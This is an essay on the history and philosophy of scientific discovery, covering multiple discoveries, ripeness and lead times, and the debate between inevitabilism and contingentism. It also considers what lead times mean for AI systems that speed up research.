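# How inevitable scientific discoveries are, and what that means for AI research acceleration

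## What it means for a discovery to be inevitable

Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science have long argued about how far discoveries depend on the people who make them. Some hold that a discovery comes once the knowledge and tools for it exist, and that its discoverer is only the first to reach it. Others hold that some discoveries would have come decades later without one particular person, or that science could have developed in an entirely different direction. This now matters in practice because AI systems do research, and how much they can change depends partly on how soon people would have made the same discoveries anyway.

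The telephone is a standard case. On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received an application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and amateur inventor. A few hours later, it received a document from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor who already held many electrical patents. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) recounts that both filings described sending speech over a wire by varying the electrical resistance of a transmitter. Bell had his patent by 7 March, the date on the National Archives' *Drawing for Improvements in Telegraphy*.

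If Bell had never lived, the world might not have had the telephone from Gray as soon as it did from Bell, even though Gray filed only a few hours after him. Gray filed a caveat, which gave notice of an idea that its inventor meant to develop, rather than a patent application. He had hit on the design in October 1875, while watching two boys play with a tin-can telephone, but he wrote to his attorney that month that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and he waited more than three months to file. He thought there was far more money in a multiplex telegraph, which would carry many messages over one wire. The attorney later explained that Gray could still contest Bell's claim by promptly filing an application, but advised against it. Gray's financial backer wanted him to stick to the multiplex telegraph, and Gray dropped the matter. In June 1876 he watched Bell demonstrate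 a telephone and still expected little from it commercially.

Without Bell, there would have been no rival claim to discourage Gray's attorney, and Gray did intend to patent the device, so he would probably have held a patent within a year or two. Bell's absence might therefore have hardly delayed the idea, but it might have delayed the telephone's use by some years, though nobody can tell how many. The German schoolmaster Johann Reis had built a device to reproduce music and the voice in 1861, and the telegraph trade had dismissed it as a curiosity. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were improved versions of instruments that Bell had tested in 1875, and they worked differently from the one in Gray's caveat. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, did hire Gray and Thomas Edison to invent around Bell's patent, according to American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal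 Telephone Patent*, but by then Bell had shown that the telephone was worth developing.

The two men also did not work in isolation. Bell learned of Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own, and each came to suspect the other of spying. Hounshell adds that it is still unclear how and when the paragraph on variable resistance got into Bell's application. Both men had also started with the same financial incentive. In 1872 Western Union had adopted a system that sent two messages at once over a single wire, and anyone who could send more stood to become rich.

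### Content, timing and order

People who call a discovery inevitable may mean that any successful science would reach the result, that someone else would have reached it soon, or that it had to come before or after certain other results. These are claims about content, timing and order, and one can be true of a discovery while another is false.

The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least imply a given correct result. His question is about the content of discoveries, not their timing. Geologists, for example, did not take continental drift seriously until the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Navy began paying for research on the ocean floor to help its submarines. Had the Navy spent the money on something else, acceptance would probably have come later. But Martin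 (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, points out that such accidents affect how science reaches its results and don't settle whether it would have reached the same ones without them. He makes the same point about the Higgs boson. If the US Congress had paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, physicists might have found the same particle earlier, and in America. Someone who firmly believes that the content of physics is inevitable can therefore accept that the dates of its discoveries are accidents.

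The discovery of quarks may have been inevitable in its timing but not in its content. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed quarks independently in 1964, so the idea would probably have appeared that year even if one of them had not proposed it. Yet the sociologist Andrew Pickering, whose argument Martin summarises, holds that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks, for instance if they had kept using cloud chambers instead of turning to accelerators. Pickering may be wrong, but the simultaneous proposals are weak evidence against him, because Gell-Mann and Zweig had learned the same physics and were trying to explain the same data. The essay *Measure for Measure* describes the intuition that a result which several researchers obtain independently must in some sense be inevitable, and probably true. This intuition confuses timing with content. Two independent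 discoveries within one scientific community are good evidence that the community was about to find something. To learn whether any successful science would find it, we would want to compare communities that developed separately, and there have been few of those.

Some discoveries have to come before others. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a map of more than 1,550 technologies, structured as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows link each technology to the ones that build on it and no path loops back to its start. If a path runs from one technology to another, the first has to come earlier, but two technologies with no path between them can come in either order. Nobody could have flown a powered airplane, for example, before someone built an engine that was light enough for its power. The theory of flight did not have to come first, though. Edgerton (2008) observes in *The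 Shock of the Old* that people flew before there was aeronautical engineering, took photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process, and built solid-state devices before solid-state physics existed. Scientists may well have been bound to explain photography eventually, but the explanation did not have to come before the invention.

### Ripe discoveries and lead times

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. The textbook example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. Another is natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace each proposed. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out multiples over the previous century and a half.

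A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group has made. The economist Matt Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that once a result is public, the people most capable of finding it for themselves read about it and turn to something else. Others may therefore have gone on to make the same discovery if it hadn't been published. The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and later scientists, unaware of them, made the same discoveries again, according to the blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which takes the case from Merton. If Cavendish had published everything, some of those results might now count as singletons.

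The *prerequisites* of a discovery are the knowledge, instruments, data, materials or computing power it requires, and a discovery is *ripe* when all of them are in place. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) estimates that the engine the airplane had lacked was available by about 1880, and that powered flight was feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the airplane had been ripe for perhaps fifteen years. AI was conceived decades before it was ripe. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what it means for a machine to be able to carry out any computation, but MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* lists what people trying to build thinking machines lacked for decades afterwards: better algorithms, more training data, more efficient hardware, and the money to buy the data and hardware.

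It is easy to overestimate how much sooner an invention could have been made. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, anyone who claims that an invention could have come much sooner must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. They must also consider cost and reliability, since an invention has to be practical as well as possible. The blog Marginal Revolution acknowledges that some seemingly neglected ideas turned out to need something that nobody yet had. It still counts the stethoscope and general anaesthesia among the few inventions that came much later than they could have.

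*Lead time* is how much earlier a discovery came than it would have without its actual discoverer. It differs from how long the discovery had been ripe before someone made it. The airplane had been ripe for about fifteen years, since the late 1880s, when the Wrights flew in 1903. Its lead time is the time from 1903 until someone else would have flown, which nobody can observe. The two are related, because if a discovery had been ripe for fifty years and nobody had made it, there is no strong reason to think that someone else would have made it soon.

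A discovery can be certain to come and still have a lead time of fifty years. Suppose a discovery is ripe and, without its actual discoverer, someone else has a 2% chance of making it each year. The probability that nobody has made it after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% after twenty years and less than 2% after two hundred. This probability approaches zero, so the discovery is as good as certain in the long run, but the average wait is 1/0.02, or fifty years.

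A yearly chance of 2% is realistic for ordinary research. Clancy takes a range of 2–3% from studies of how often scientists find that someone else reached their result first, and runs the same calculation over twenty years. He cautions that the yearly chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as the field moves on, and that important ideas may attract rivals much faster than the average paper does. Calling a discovery "certain" also assumes that people keep looking for it. Kinzel points out in *State of the field* that even the physicist Steven Weinberg, who expected physics to arrive at a final theory from any cultural starting point, accepted that a collapse in funding could end particle physics.

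### Why lead times matter for automated researchers

An *automated researcher* is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from choosing a question to checking the answer, with little human direction. If most lead times are short, a large supply of automated researchers lets people learn much the same things a little sooner, but if many are long, it lets people now alive learn things that would otherwise be discovered only after their deaths.

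A discovery with a 2% chance of being made each year has about a 45% chance of being made within thirty years. If automated researchers raised the yearly chance to 20%, it would almost certainly be made in that time, and the average wait would fall from fifty years to five. The same tenfold speedup would save less than half a year on a discovery that somebody would have made within six months anyway, and few people outside the field would notice.

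This assumes that the yearly chance of discovery rises in proportion to the amount of searching, and that the prerequisites for the discovery are in place. Often they are not. Physicists could not observe the Higgs boson until they had a suitable collider, however many of them were thinking about it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks how much sooner nanotechnology would come with an army of AIs that match human abilities, or that work a hundred times faster. The answer depends largely on whether nanotechnology is short of researchers or instruments.

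AI systems already do much of what the definition describes. In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz reports supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation that led to a paper in two weeks. Such work usually takes a year. Schwartz still found his own expertise essential for catching errors. Later models can do much more. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, does a growing share of their research, and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Schwartz's two weeks measure how fast the work went once someone had chosen the problem, but lead time depends on how long it would have taken someone else to choose it.

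The same distinction applies to a *takeoff*, a period in which progress accelerates because AI speeds up its own development. Better AI comes partly from discoveries, such as new training methods. If the next ones are ripe and need only someone to think of them, automated researchers could make them quickly. If they require more chips or data, extra researchers will help less. Lead times also affect *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. A company whose discoveries have lead times of a few months should expect competitors to find them independently in about that time, even if it keeps them completely secret. If the lead times were decades, competitors would need a leak, or automated researchers of their own that could make the discoveries sooner.

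## The view that discoveries come when conditions are ripe

In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) argued that a period's discoveries depend on the knowledge its people inherit, and hardly at all on who those people are. He thought the share of gifted people in any large group stays about the same from one century to the next. Athenians in 450 BC can hardly have differed in heredity from Athenians in 550 BC, yet they had achieved far more. If talent stays constant, it can't explain why achievement changes. Kroeber thought that a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have added less to science than a dozen mediocre researchers in the twentieth century.

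Kroeber's main evidence was multiples, discoveries that two or more people made independently. Darwin left natural selection unpublished for twenty years, until Wallace's account of the same idea prompted him to publish. Kroeber asked his readers to imagine that Wallace had died at sea and Darwin of an illness a few years later. He was sure that others would have done their work "immediately, as history reckons time". This goes further than his evidence, which shows that Wallace could have replaced Darwin but not that a third person was about to replace Wallace.

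Kroeber's other favourite case was Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of heredity in 1865. Biologists took almost no notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak found the same laws within weeks of one another. Kroeber concluded that nobody could have discovered Mendelian heredity before 1900, but Mendel already had, using pea plants and simple arithmetic. The laws had therefore been ripe for at least 35 years, but in 1865 they had no audience that could see why they mattered. The case is good evidence that a discovery changes a science only when other scientists are ready for it, but poor evidence that a discovery comes soon once it is ripe.

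The linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir replied in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917) that Kroeber had chosen the easiest examples. Sapir agreed that the growth of knowledge is somewhat inevitable, but he attributed much of this to the fact that scientists study a fixed world, rather than to any social force. He thought individuals had made far more difference in religion, philosophy and art. If he was right, the discovery of oxygen or of a planet should be more inevitable than a choice of concepts or notation, which depends less on what the world is like.

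In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 multiples, collected from histories of science and technology. For example, four people observed sunspots in 1611, and at least six claimed to have invented the electric railway. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly quotes their question: given railways and electric motors, wasn't the electric railway inevitable? The list made multiples look too common to dismiss as curiosities, but Ogburn and Thomas were generous about what they included. One entry credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart, which gives little reason to think that discoveries come promptly.

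### Merton's argument

Robert Merton generalized from these examples. In a 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that look like singletons. He argued that multiples are common, and that many singletons would have become multiples if the first publication hadn't stopped other people's work. He also argued that scientists race to publish because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, and that when a scientist left results unpublished, others found them again.

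Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Discoveries therefore still depend on what people do. A practical need or developments within the science may draw investigators' attention, but need is not enough by itself. Seventeenth-century sailors badly wanted a way to find their longitude, and Newton's theory of the moon's motion was partly a response, but astronomers' measurements were not yet accurate enough for sailors to find longitude from the moon's position.

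Merton's 1961 paper analysed 264 multiples to show that they are common. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, six had five, eight had six, one had seven and two had nine. Eleven cases with six or more discoverers is surprisingly many. If every discovery had the same chances of attracting discoverers, we would expect fewer than one such case, judging by the numbers with two and three. Some discoveries evidently attracted many more people than others did, or some of the discoverers influenced one another.

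These counts come from searches for multiples and don't include the total number of discoveries, so 264 could be most of the important discoveries in the period or a tiny fraction of them. Merton's supporters reply that the true number of multiples is far higher. Kelly points out that historians study the notebooks of only the most famous scientists, that some duplicate discoveries are secret or in obscure languages, and that once a result is public, anyone who reaches it independently seems only to have confirmed it. All this is true, but the total number of discoveries is still missing. Estimating how common multiples are requires a set of discoveries chosen without regard to how many people made them, which is what later researchers have used.

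The premise about interrupted work is easier to support. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described abandoning a set of questions he had started on after noticing that several other authors had begun working on them. If one of those authors then found the answer, the discovery would look like a singleton, although Hadamard might have made it too. Merton mentions an American information exchange whose purposes included sparing scientists the distress of learning, after finishing a manuscript, that someone else had already done the work. Scientists who use such a service produce fewer multiples, even if their discoveries are just as replaceable.

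The hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because a discovery made by two people counts as a multiple and one made by a single person can be explained as a multiple that publication cut short. Merton treated singletons as needing special explanation, but a singleton looks the same whether a rival was a month behind or nobody else was looking. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence about what rivals were doing.

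Merton found some of this evidence in how scientists behave. They keep early results secret, publish prematurely, and fight over who came first. In one survey, eminent American scientists named rivalry more often than any motive except curiosity. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography says its subject cared little about priority, a dispute over priority will probably turn up a few pages later. For example, Harvey Cushing wrote that the surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, Halsted complains in a letter that he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

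The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Scientists know their own fields, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought nobody else was close. They may still overestimate the risk of being beaten. Even a small chance of being second is reason enough to rush if a scientist stands to lose most of the credit for ten years' work. Scientists also don't always rush, since Darwin and Gray both delayed.

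Unpublished results are the best evidence of the four because they come closest to an experiment. Publication could neither help other researchers nor stop them from working on the same problem, so historians can see what happened without the first discoverer's influence. Besides Cavendish's results, Kelly points to several in the notebooks of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. But others did not always rediscover such results quickly. Cavendish found in 1781 that the electric current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage, and Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827. If a 46-year gap counts as support for Merton's hypothesis, the hypothesis is about whether a discovery comes, not how soon.

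Merton himself saw a gap in the argument. He wrote that we usually know about the people who made a discovery but not about those who tried and failed, so we don't know how many scientists must work on a problem to make its solution likely within a given time. Officials who funded research in the 1950s and 1960s worried about wasteful duplication, but Merton concluded that if they cut the grants on a hard problem to one or two, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Duplication also protects a discovery from neglect, since several announcements are harder to miss than one. If two other botanists had published Mendel's laws in the 1860s, biologists might not have overlooked them.

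### What a genius contributes

Merton argued that great scientists matter even though other people would eventually make all of their discoveries, because it would take a considerable number of other scientists to match one genius. His evidence was that the greatest scientists had taken part in many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Kelly counts thirty for the physicist Lord Kelvin.

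So a scientist can be replaceable in each discovery and still matter a great deal. How much the scientist matters depends partly on whether the discoveries build on one another. If someone makes ten unrelated discoveries that would each otherwise have come two years later, science without that person would get each of them two years late. But if each discovery requires the one before, the delays can add up, and the last may come as much as twenty years late.

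Merton's evidence leaves open the possibility that some discoveries depended on one particular scientist. Kelvin's thirty multiples show that others could do much of what he did, but counting a scientist's multiples can't show which of the other results nobody else would have reached. The dispute about genius is about those results, and for them Merton has to rely on the argument that singletons are interrupted multiples.

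### Breakthroughs that displace the same paper

Merton's ideas about multiples also reached people building tools to track research. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls coming across a 1961 article by Merton while developing the Science Citation Index, which records which papers cite which and was meant partly to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, have since used citations to look for multiples among tens of millions of papers.

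They rely on the disruption index, which measures how far later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. For any paper, let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 100 cite only its references, D is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. D ranges from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when every later paper cites only the new paper. Most papers score close to zero because the work they cite is much better known than they are.

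Li and colleagues argue that a high score means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. That reference typically receives about 40% of the citations to a paper's references, so a paper can't score highly unless it competes well with it. They treat papers that displace the same reference as functionally equivalent, meaning that the papers independently build on the same idea to address similar problems. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect triple helix. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also rejected the triple helix in a paper that year, so Li and colleagues count the two papers as a multiple.

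Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. Breakthroughs came in groups whose sizes had a long tail, meaning that most were small but a few were much larger than the Poisson distribution predicts for independent chance events. They found the same long tail in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton, and in 880 from a database of protein structures. They conclude that Merton had the mathematics wrong but was right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

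The long tail is probably real, since it appears in lists that people compiled in very different ways and in Merton's own numbers. The inference from the long tail to inevitability is much weaker, because two papers can displace the same earlier paper without making the same discovery. According to the data, Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection currents. A paper that displaced Rayleigh's by giving a better account of convection would form a multiple with Lorenz's, even if its authors knew nothing about chaos.

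To check that high-scoring papers address the same subject as the work they displace, Li and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields, such as molecular biology. A high-scoring paper shared a field with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% for a random pair. But almost any paper will be closer in subject to its most-cited reference than to a random paper, whether or not it displaces anything. A field as broad as molecular biology also contains thousands of different discoveries. And the check compares a paper with its reference, but it would need to show that the two papers that displaced the reference found the same thing.

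A shared reference also doesn't show that the discoverers worked independently. The same people may have written both papers, or one team may have read the other's. The DNA example is a bad one in this respect because Watson and Crick used Franklin's data. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, remarks on Watson's determination to get what he needed from "sometimes reluctant, sometimes inadvertent collaborators". The two papers appeared a few pages apart in the same volume of *Nature*, and Franklin and Gosling's did not propose the pairing of bases that explains how DNA can be copied. Watson and Crick finished first with the other team's help, though both teams were clearly closing in on the same structure and Franklin might well have reached it.

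The index can also miss genuine multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, consider two papers that report the same breakthrough. If every later paper cites both and nothing earlier, each scores 1. But if one of the two cites the other, its score falls to −1, because every later paper that cites it also cites one of its references. Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure from the wider network of citations and examined the ten papers on which it disagreed most with the disruption index. All ten belonged to such pairs or groups, but some of these were pairs by the same authors, which are not multiples in Merton's sense.

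Selecting papers with a high D therefore misses some true multiples and includes papers that are merely related. Li and colleagues showed that influential papers often cluster around the same earlier work. We would expect this if Merton's theory were right, but also if one exceptional paper opened a field and many different discoveries followed.

### When two discoveries are the same

The difficulty is much older than the disruption index. Ogburn and Thomas left the circulation of the blood off their list because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey contributed such different things, but they kept the conservation of energy. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn examined that second case in a 1959 essay. Between 1842 and 1847, Julius Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann Helmholtz each announced some version of the principle, and Kuhn named eight others who had grasped part of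 it around the same time. Yet hardly any two of them said the same thing. Mayer started from the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics, and Joule from measurements of the heat that electric currents and machines produced.

Kuhn thought these people had simultaneously found the pieces from which physicists soon assembled the theory. He still explained the timing by conditions they shared, including widespread interest in engines and newly discovered ways to turn electricity, heat and motion into one another. The historian Yehuda Elkana objected in 1970 that this was not a simultaneous discovery, since the supposed discoverers had worked on different problems and found different answers. The disagreement matters for lead times. If Joule and Mayer found different parts of the theory, it needed both, and losing one of them might have delayed it, whereas either could have replaced the other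 if they found the same thing.

This objection doesn't apply to some multiples. In mathematics, one can compare two theorems and see whether they state the same thing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects many examples. One is the theorem that a certain puzzle about logical formulas is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stephen Cook proved it in Toronto, and Leonid Levin found essentially the same result in the Soviet Union. Whitty went looking for such cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common multiples are in mathematics, but they do show that some multiples are more than different discoveries that historians describe in the same words.

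Outside mathematics, how inevitable a discovery seems depends a good deal on how specifically it is described. Kelly argues that the electric light bulb was inevitable, but that a bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo was not. He cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. This is strong evidence that someone would make a wire glow inside a glass bulb, but weaker evidence that someone would make a bulb people would buy, which the earlier inventors had failed to do. When a discovery is described more vaguely, more people turn out to have made it, but we can infer less from its inevitability about when anyone could have used it.

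Independence raises a similar problem, because discoverers in the same period are never entirely independent. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus on population. This fits Merton's theory that people who inherit the same knowledge tend to find the same things. Cases in which one discoverer learned from another, as Watson and Crick did from Franklin, do count against it. Historians also dispute how far de Vries had worked out the laws of heredity before he read Mendel's paper.

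Wartime secrecy provides a cleaner test. The historian Spencer Weart, whose work Kelly describes, studied six teams that each derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to predict whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. One team was in France, one in Germany, one in the Soviet Union and three in the United States, and secrecy kept them largely ignorant of one another's work. All six started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which was public by early 1939. It would be hard to find better evidence that a result was ripe and would have come within a few years whoever was missing. But the teams wrote the formula differently, made different assumptions and disagreed about how much it mattered. Four largely ignored it as mere theory, and only two used it in their experiments.

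## The view that science could have turned out otherwise

Kroeber and Merton asked whether other people would have made the same discoveries. Some philosophers and historians ask whether a successful science had to include those discoveries.

Hacking named the two sides of this argument in his 1999 book *The Social Construction of What?* and stated his question most precisely in a paper the next year. He asked whether every successful inquiry into much the same subject would at least "implicitly contain or imply" whatever ours has got right. *Inevitabilism* is the view that it would. *Contingentism* is the view that an equally successful science could have reached results that are not equivalent to ours. Kinzel explains that by results Hacking meant theories and experimental facts, but not technology or the social effects of science. The word "implicitly" lets inevitabilists allow some variety.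 Physicists on another planet could use different mathematics and never write down a particular law of ours, as long as that law followed from what they did write down.

In *Sokal's Hoax*, Weinberg (1996) predicted that if we ever translate the scientific works of creatures on a distant planet, we will find that they discovered the same laws we did. He accepted that society can influence which questions scientists ask, but denied that it can influence which answers are correct. In *The Revolution That Didn't Happen*, he compared the progress of physics to evolution running backward, with separate branches merging. The sciences of light, electricity and magnetism merged in the nineteenth century, and physicists later combined the result with their theories of other forces. If all of physics is heading for a single theory, where physicists start has little effect on the theory they eventually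 reach.

Weinberg's evidence was that the laws of physics work and that scientists of every nation understand them in the same way. The second point is weak because those scientists learned the same physics. Weinberg considered whether their agreement might reflect Western influence or entrenched authority, and replied that authority counts for very little in physics. But shared training could lead scientists to agree even if they don't defer to authority.

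### Three alternative histories

Pickering set out his case for a physics without quarks in *Constructing Quarks* (1984). In *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, Trizio explains why Pickering thought physicists had so much freedom. An experiment involves a theory of the subject, a theory of how the instruments work, the instruments themselves, and methods for analysing the data. When the outcome disappoints physicists, they can adjust any of these until everything fits together. If several combinations would fit equally well, physicists could have stopped at a different one. Pickering wrote that particle physicists "never seem to have been obliged to make the decisions they did".

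This is a claim about content, and physicists have disputed it. Riordan (2003), in *Science Fashions and Scientific Fact*, recalls working on the electron-scattering experiments that found quarks. When the experiments began in the late 1960s, quarks ranked low among particle theories, and even Gell-Mann doubted that they were real objects, so the experimenters were hardly adjusting their equipment to suit a fashionable theory. Fashion is therefore less likely to have produced the result, though physicists may still have had some choice about how to interpret the data. A reviewer of Pickering's book in Physics Today (1985) thought that the old and new theories were both useful because each reflected something of reality.

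The larger problem is that nobody has built a successful physics without quarks. As Hacking describes Pickering's claim, the alternative physics would also have been successful by standards that developed along with it. That makes equal success easier to assert and harder to check. Hacking took a middle position. In Martin's summary, history determines which questions make sense to scientists and interest them, but once they have asked a question and got an answer from nature, that answer is inevitable in a meaningful sense. On this view, another science might have answered different questions, but its answers would not have contradicted ours.

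James Cushing made a better-developed case in a 1994 book on quantum mechanics, because the alternative theory exists. In the standard "Copenhagen" version of quantum mechanics, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version in which every particle always has a definite position and moves deterministically. The two versions share the same mathematical formalism and predict the same experimental results. In Bohm's version, a particle's velocity can depend on the positions of distant particles. Many physicists dislike this non-locality, but Trizio points out that the standard version has non-local effects too.

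Cushing argued that physicists could have worked out Bohm's version in the 1920s with the theoretical tools they had. They would have needed a few more results, such as a proof that the theory's instantaneous effects do not conflict with relativity's ban on faster-than-light signals. They might well then have preferred it to the Copenhagen version, because it was closer to the classical physics they knew. By 1952 they were used to the Copenhagen version, and Bohm's seemed strange. Louis de Broglie had presented an early form of the idea in 1927 but soon gave it up, so the idea was within reach, but physicists also needed good answers to the objections.

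Cushing argues that physicists' choice between two versions of quantum mechanics may have depended on which arguments they heard first. These versions differ much less in content than the alternatives in Pickering's case, though. Engineers could have designed the same transistors with either one, and an inevitabilist can accept Cushing's whole account while insisting that the formalism was bound to come.

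The historian Peter Bowler imagined biology without Darwin. In Kinzel's summary, if Darwin had not written *On the Origin of Species*, biologists would have had no theory of natural selection, and theories of evolution towards a predetermined goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century. The obvious objection is that Wallace had the same idea. Bowler's scenario therefore requires that Wallace could not have persuaded biologists without Darwin's book. That is quite possible, since someone can think of a theory without being able to convince others of it.

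Bowler's case is at least about timing. If biologists without Darwin would have accepted natural selection later, perhaps after they understood heredity, then he changed the date and order of the discoveries. He changed the long-term content of biology only if they would never have reached natural selection, or anything equivalent, without him.

### What counts as a different science

The philosopher Léna Soler set out the conditions a contingentist claim must meet to be seriously controversial. The alternative science it describes must be as successful as actual science. It must also be irreducibly different, for example because it is logically incompatible with our science or requires different things to exist. And it must remain different in the long run, because if the two eventually converged, an inevitabilist could call the alternative a detour to the same science.

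Bohm's mechanics comes closest to meeting these conditions. It makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, gives an incompatible account of what particles do, and has not merged with the standard version in more than seventy years. Bowler doesn't claim that his alternative biology would have been as successful as ours. Pickering's physics would meet all three conditions if it could be built, but nobody knows whether it can.

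Kinzel objects that Soler's conditions exclude many claims people actually make. In the 1970s, for example, physicists rejected reports of strong gravitational waves. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that accepting the reports would have been just as rational, but he didn't claim that physics built on them would have been equally successful in the long run. It probably would not have been, because the waves physicists detected in 2015 were far too weak for the early detectors to register. Physicists who had accepted the reports would eventually have had to explain why better instruments found so much less.

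Hacking asked his readers to rate themselves from 1, for a strong inevitabilist, to 5, for a strong contingentist, and gave himself a 2. Martin argues that no such scale can work, because the people in this debate disagree about which parts of science could have been different and what those parts depend on. Hacking thought scientists might have asked other questions. The philosopher Howard Sankey thinks they might have collected other evidence or used other techniques. Cushing thought they might have chosen differently between theories that fit the evidence equally well, and Pickering thought they might have believed in different particles. A single number can't describe the position of someone who holds that funding almost entirely determines which data scientists collect, but also that no successful physics could do without electrons.

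Martin also separates two meanings of "contingent". It can mean that an outcome would have been different if earlier conditions had been different, or that the outcome is unpredictable even from identical conditions. Almost every inevitabilist accepts some contingency of the first kind. If the Bragg family had not gone into physics, X-ray crystallography would have developed differently, and the structure of DNA would have been discovered in a different way.

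Kinzel turns these distinctions into a classification based on four questions: how the alternative could have come about, which part of science would differ, by what standard we should judge the alternative, and how it relates to actual science. The answers are quite different across the three histories.

| | Pickering: physics without quarks | Cushing: Bohm's mechanics | Bowler: biology without Darwin |
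|---|---|---|---|
| How it could have come about | Physicists make other choices about instruments, data and theory | Someone works out and defends Bohm's version in the 1920s | Darwin never writes his book |
| What would differ | Theories and accepted experimental facts | The interpretation of quantum mechanics | The accepted theory of how evolution works |
| How good it would be | As successful by its own standards | Equally good at predicting experiments | No claim of equal success |
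| How it relates to actual science | No quarks or anything equivalent | Same formalism, incompatible account of particles | Evolution towards a goal instead of natural selection |
| Kind of claim | Content | Order, affecting content | Timing and order, possibly content |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If historians proved that Bohm's version of quantum mechanics could have become the standard one in the 1920s, that would be almost no evidence about whether physics could do without quarks.

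### "Put up or shut up"

Inevitabilists often challenge contingentists to produce the alternative science or stop talking about it, a demand Hacking called "put up or shut up." The historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller, for instance, suggested that biologists need not have thought of the genetic code as the master controller of the organism. To meet the challenge, she would have to describe another molecular biology and show how it could have developed.

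Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, replies that no philosopher could build a rival to molecular biology alone, because the original took generations of scientists and enormous resources. He adds that failing to produce an alternative doesn't show that none exists. Kidd thinks inevitabilists also overestimate what people can know, because they would have to show that the questions, methods and institutions behind a result were inevitable too. If they merely assume those conditions, he argues, they have conceded that the result was contingent on them.

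*Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* (Aylward, 2019) sets out two further replies from Soler. First, scientists usually try to settle on one theory and give little support to its rivals, so we would expect few developed alternatives even if many were possible. Second, inevitabilists can reject any alternative that contingentists produce by saying that it isn't genuine science, that it answers different questions, or that it is less successful. If those objections fail, they can say that the alternative is only temporarily as good and that further research will favour one side. Soler considers Bohm's mechanics a convincing alternative, but many inevitabilists are unlikely to be persuaded by it.

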